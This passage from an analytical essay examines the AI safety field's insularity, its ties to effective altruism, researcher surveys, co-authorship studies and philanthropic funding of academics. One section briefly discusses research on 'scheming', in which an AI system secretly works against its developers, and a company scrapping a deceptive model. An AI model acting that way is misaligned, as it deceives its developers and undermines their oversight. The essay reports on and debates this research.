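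Critics of AI safety often complain that its researchers rely on their friends to check their work, but Ahmed's paper has a similar problem. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on ideology and power in AI, to which Torres and Gebru also contributed. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who said that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. They arranged it this way because many of the papers had been hard to publish. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had objected that the papers were too negative about the community or generalized too much about people, and he took this as pressure to go easy on computer scientists. Some of those reviewers may have been right about the generalizing.

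*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's work to propose a code for researchers, because the community relies so heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require them to share their materials publicly and document how they tested their claims, so that outsiders could check a result without knowing the author's personal connections.

People inside the field have similar complaints. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. When he asked what mistakes the field had made, eight said it was too insular. Two of the eight thought it had dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, two said it ignored other disciplines, and two disliked the rationalists' jargon.

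Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, made a version of the complaint about other disciplines. She argued that alignment researchers often talk about "human values" as though everyone accepted the same list, whereas social scientists think norms come from how people behave toward one another. Her example was that signs telling people to wear masks stayed up long after the pandemic. Everybody knew that the signs no longer applied, except perhaps in a hospital, but a machine would have to learn this by watching people.

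Four of McLean's interviewees thought that people in AI safety deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, went further and said that longtermism had been developed "basically so that AI safety could be the most important cause" in effective altruists' calculations. The usual criticism is the reverse, that longtermism led effective altruists to AI. Elmore's account is doubtful as a history of the idea, since Bostrom was already making the argument about future lives in 2003, before the effective altruism movement existed. But it could be partly right about why some effective altruists adopted longtermism.

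McLean says he chose people for their seniority and varied opinions, but also because he could reach them. Everyone he asked took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Many interviewees criticized Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from it was available. McLean didn't raise every subject with everyone, so the nine who didn't call the field insular may not have disagreed with those who did. One interviewee, FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave, said the field's track record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world."

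None of this evidence shows that anyone left effective altruism. Steinhardt was a member when he criticized the movement in 2014, and people who call a community closed-minded may still plan to stay in it.

McLean compares his project with earlier interviews by Vael Gates, who mostly talked to people outside the field. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two of the largest machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. This fits Bowman's impression, from the same year, that most researchers didn't know the arguments. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 (24 percent) showed some interest. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected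 the arguments.

### Comparing effective altruists with alignment researchers

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* suggests that alignment researchers have different values from effective altruists and are not simply effective altruists with technical jobs. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. The effective altruists valued compassion significantly more, while the alignment researchers leaned more toward valuing liberty. About 80 percent of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 55 percent of the alignment researchers. Men outnumbered women two to one among the effective altruists and nine to one among the alignment researchers.

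The design of AE Studio's surveys rules out the most useful comparison, because the results can't show how many alignment researchers are also effective altruists. AE Studio meant its EA sample to exclude people involved in technical alignment work, so an effective altruist who did alignment research was supposed to fill in the other form and would have counted as an alignment researcher. The alignment sample may well include many effective altruists whose values differ from those of effective altruists in other jobs.

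AE Studio also recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which a professor who avoids both communities would not have seen. Respondents named Carnegie Mellon, Dalhousie and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but most of the organizations they listed were companies, nonprofits and training programs.

The effective altruists in the survey rated global health and animal welfare, on average, as more promising causes than AI risk, but they predicted that other effective altruists would put AI risk first. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus.

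The members AE Studio surveyed seem to prefer EA's more attractive causes, which fits poorly with the common criticism that those causes serve as cover for stranger ones. On the Overthink podcast, Ahmed recommended a version of this criticism by Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes a "public" EA, concerned with causes such as animal welfare, from a "core" EA concerned with AI and transhumanist ideas. Gleiberman could reply that the core consists of leaders and donors, whom a survey of forum readers would mostly miss, and that AE Studio left out the people who work on AI. Still, if she is right about the leaders, many members disagree with them.

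### Members who avoid the name

The people Ahmed met in 2019 were early examples of people who decline to be called effective altruists, and such examples have since become easier to find. In 2025 Daniela Amodei declined the name, as did the EA Forum user who was dismayed by the movement's stance on superintelligence.

Nobody seems to have counted how many other members have stopped using the name "effective altruism", though the Trump administration's attacks have since given them another reason to. If committed members increasingly avoid the name, a professor who rejects it will be giving even weaker evidence than now that she is outside the movement, since rejecting it won't distinguish her from people who regularly attend its conferences.

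### Who writes papers with whom

Unlike interview answers, publication records can't be adjusted to suit the person asking. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used them to measure the distance between safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one term from a list of safety and ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

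Roytburg and Miller labeled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers. They report that, among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people on the same side.

Any two specialties would be separated in much the same way, so the separation doesn't by itself show that a group is a closed community or a movement. Heart surgeons and dentists, for example, seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller found that the separation was greater than it would be if they had assigned the labels at random, but the same test would give that result for heart surgeons and dentists.

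Some of their other figures make the gap look smaller. Just over half of the repeat authors (2,328) had keywords from both lists in their work. Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the two sides depended on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors appear on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels were randomly shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in AI have a very large number of co-authors.

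The better evidence of a gap is that 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics authors were linked within five steps, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller write in their background section that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety. But they didn't measure anyone's membership or funding, so their results don't show how many people in the field are effective altruists.

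According to Transformer, a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A professor with twenty papers on the subject could therefore be excluded, which is a reason not to treat forum membership as a list of the people in the field.

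### Safety research outside the existential-risk tradition

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) sorted safety papers by the kind of risk they address. They searched two large databases of academic work, added papers linked to 11 influential ones, and read through the 2,783 candidates to select 383. Of the eight kinds of risk, the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that misreads a slightly blurred image. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems and included the papers on existential risk, among others.

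Their method made some of this result likely. One of their search terms was "robust", which is bound to turn up many papers about noise. They dropped papers whose stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI, but they also left out most unreviewed papers and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Their search ended in November 2023, before much of the recent growth in the field. So we can't use their numbers to estimate what share of safety research concerns existential risk. The numbers do show that a large body of safety research, with its own methods and journals, has little to do with that risk.

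Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say that the common association of AI safety with EA, rationalism and longtermism troubles people who build safe systems without sharing those views. An engineer who keeps robots from hitting people, for example, probably wouldn't trace her field to a philosopher's book about superintelligence.

Most AI researchers favored safety work in a broad sense. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The survey described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. In a similar survey in 2016, 47 percent wanted safety to have more priority, although the two surveys may have defined it differently. A professor who called for more safety research in 2021 was agreeing with most of her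 colleagues, and they were clearly not all effective altruists.

Vocabulary is also an unreliable way to identify effective altruists. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that work on present-day AI systems and work on hypothetical future ones share many terms, such as "corrigibility", which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Using such a term, or "AI safety" itself, doesn't show which tradition a speaker comes from.

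Slang is a little more revealing. Two of McLean's interviewees complained about the terms "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and "HPMOR", the abbreviated title of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Someone who uses "HPMOR" in conversation has almost certainly spent time around rationalists. But they may have read the story as a teenager and hated it, and rationalists aren't the same group as effective altruists.

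### Neighbors who keep their distance

Some university researchers study the same systems as the alignment community but are wary of it. Naomi Saphra, who compared the community's approach to religious recruitment, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, she and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why their colleagues in language research were taking up "mechanistic interpretability", the branch most popular with the alignment community: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

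The joke is about incentives and doesn't mention anyone's ethics. A professor could move into mechanistic interpretability because of these incentives without having an opinion about future generations, and a count of interpretability papers would then overstate the size of the alignment community.

Other language researchers told Transformer that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so "reinvent" methods that already exist. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh partly support this criticism, noting that although the name "mechanistic interpretability" became prominent recently, researchers have been developing interpretability methods since the rise of deep learning, usually under the name "explainable AI". Krueger made a similar complaint in 2023.

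The distance may be shrinking because students want to work on the subject. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to the MATS training program, which relies on EA-aligned donors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer doesn't report whether Saphra or Wiegreffe accepts or rejects the effective-altruist label. They expressed wariness about a research community and its incentives.

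A 2025 paper, also quoted by Transformer, compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with earlier research on ape language. In the 1970s several teams reported teaching chimpanzees sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then watched recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his trainers and responding to their prompts. The trainers were sincere and had badly wanted Nim to talk.

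According to the paper, AI safety researchers run the same risk. The paper grants that most of them are sincerely worried about society, but says that worried people may read too much into signs of "rogue" behavior. This is a good reason to have outsiders repeat the experiments, but it is less convincing as an account of all the evidence we now have. OpenAI gave up a product when it scrapped its deceptive model in 2026, and companies seldom do that because of wishful thinking.

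Membership in EA hardly matters to the argument. Someone who had never heard of effective altruism could misread a chimpanzee.

### How much money there is

Between January 2024 and late 2025, Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million toward groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Transformer doesn't say how much went to universities and how much to nonprofits and individuals, so the total shows only the most that universities could have received from this program.

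Judging by individual grants, the university money seems concentrated. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $21.8 million for Russell's center, Bengio's institute, Aaronson, Bowman, and Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, with 81 percent of it for Russell's center. The total excludes the large 2022 round of awards, whose individual amounts aren't public, and well-known recipients may not be typical.

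A professor who takes one of these grants, which people call "EA money", is connected to a few donors and their staff, whose priorities many effective altruists don't share. AE Studio noticed that spending on different causes matched what effective altruists thought the movement believed better than it matched their own views. Its explanation was that large funders such as Open Philanthropy care much more about existential risk than the membership does.

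In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed complains that work based on the prospect of AGI gets far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI, though she gives no figures. If she is right, the imbalance affects which researchers have labs and students, regardless of what they think of effective altruism.

### Does shared money mean lost independence?

A critic who finds a grant from an EA-linked donor has found a reason to look more closely. It helps to ask whether the researcher held her view before the grant, whether she has contradicted the funder, and whether she could have found money elsewhere. The answers for five researchers who have taken such grants are mixed:

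| Researcher | Held the view first? | Contradicted the funder? | Had other money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes, by 2014, two years before his center's founding grant | Mostly not, though he disagrees with some of the movement's philosophers | Not enough to open the center |
| Sam Bowman | Yes, in print six months before the 2022 awards | Partly: he denies that effective altruists have a special claim on the ideas | Yes, from government and companies |
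| Scott Aaronson | Yes, more than two years before his grant | Apparently not | Uncertain, since public funding was shrinking |
| Dan Hendrycks | Unclear | Yes, on longtermism and on which research deserves support | Some, though he called effective altruists "the only game in town" |
| David Krueger | Yes, about eight years before his Cambridge group's grant | Partly: he thinks much of the safety community trusts AI companies too much | Yes, at least since 2025, through a Canadian research chair |

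Four of the five held their views before they received grants, so the grants can't have created those views. A grant could still keep a researcher from changing her mind later. If she comes to doubt that AI is dangerous, she has to worry about the students whose salaries depend on the grant being renewed. Her students may also have chosen the subject because her lab had money for it.

Contradicting a funder is stronger evidence of independence when the funder cares about the answer. Coefficient Giving presumably doesn't mind if a grantee thinks she owes more to her daughter than to a stranger. Hendrycks came closer to a sensitive subject when he called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The hardest test would be to publish strong evidence that the risk of catastrophe is small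 and then apply for more money, which none of the five seems to have done.

Transformer itself passes a milder version of the test. It published a long article arguing that the AI safety field is too closed to outsiders, and it named its own main funder as part of the network. But the article accepts that the risks deserve serious attention, so it differs from the funder only on how to do the work.

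A lack of other funding is harder to interpret, because it can support both critics and defenders. It makes accepting a grant weaker evidence of what a researcher believes, but it also makes her more dependent on the donor, whose money she could not replace.

The answer also varies with the subject and the year. Schmidt Sciences and British public research funds supported Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's paper arguing that safety is much broader than existential risk. A professor who wanted to study AI takeover in 2016 would have had much more trouble getting such support. Even public funding may not be fully independent. Ahmed told the Overthink podcast that the philanthropies behind AI safety had helped set up pools of about $20 million in grants at the National Science Foundation. A researcher with one of these grants might truthfully thank a government agency even though part of the money came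 from those philanthropies.

### Choosing people who agree and changing people who don't

A donor's grantees may agree with it because it changed their minds or because it funded people who already agreed, and a list of grantees doesn't show which.

Suppose 20 out of 100 AI professors think AI could cause a catastrophe and 80 don't. A donor that shares this concern funds 15 of the 20, as well as five of the 80 because it needs their technical skills, and none of the professors change their minds.

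| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a grant | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Without a grant | 5 | 75 | 6% |

In this example, the grants did not change any professor's opinion. But professors with grants are twelve times as likely to be worried as those without, so a journalist comparing the two rows could easily conclude that the money had influenced them.

The donor has still changed the field, because grants pay for students. Suppose each professor with a grant trains three students who stay in the field, each of the others trains one, and students are as likely to be worried as the professors who train them. The funded professors then produce 60 researchers, 45 of them worried, and the rest produce 80, only five of them worried. Including the professors, the field now has 240 people, 70 of them worried, so the worried share has risen from 20 percent to 29 percent even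 though nobody changed their mind. Gebru's complaint about the power of money applies fully here. A defender may be right that no professor ever changed her views to please a donor, but that does not answer the complaint.

Grants often seem to change what people work on more than what they believe. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching so they could do research. She said the professors thought of it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind the money. It would be a mistake to call them effective altruists, though the fund got a semester of their time for a subject it had chosen. Saphra and Wiegreffe's joke about grants and pizza describes the same kind of incentive.

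The field's methods have changed too, though it is harder to know how much the funders influenced this. *What just happened?*, a post on a rationalist forum, says that alignment research became more practical and experimental around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active. The new funder may have preferred experiments, but Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave McLean a simpler explanation in an interview. He said that for years researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once such models existed, researchers would probably have started testing them whoever was paying.

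Separating the two effects would require comparing researchers who narrowly won a grant with similar researchers who narrowly missed one, and asking both groups about AI risk before the decision and again a few years later. If the winners became more worried and the others didn't, the money would be the likely cause. No one appears to have done this. Coefficient Giving would be well placed to run the comparison, since it knows which applicants it turned down.
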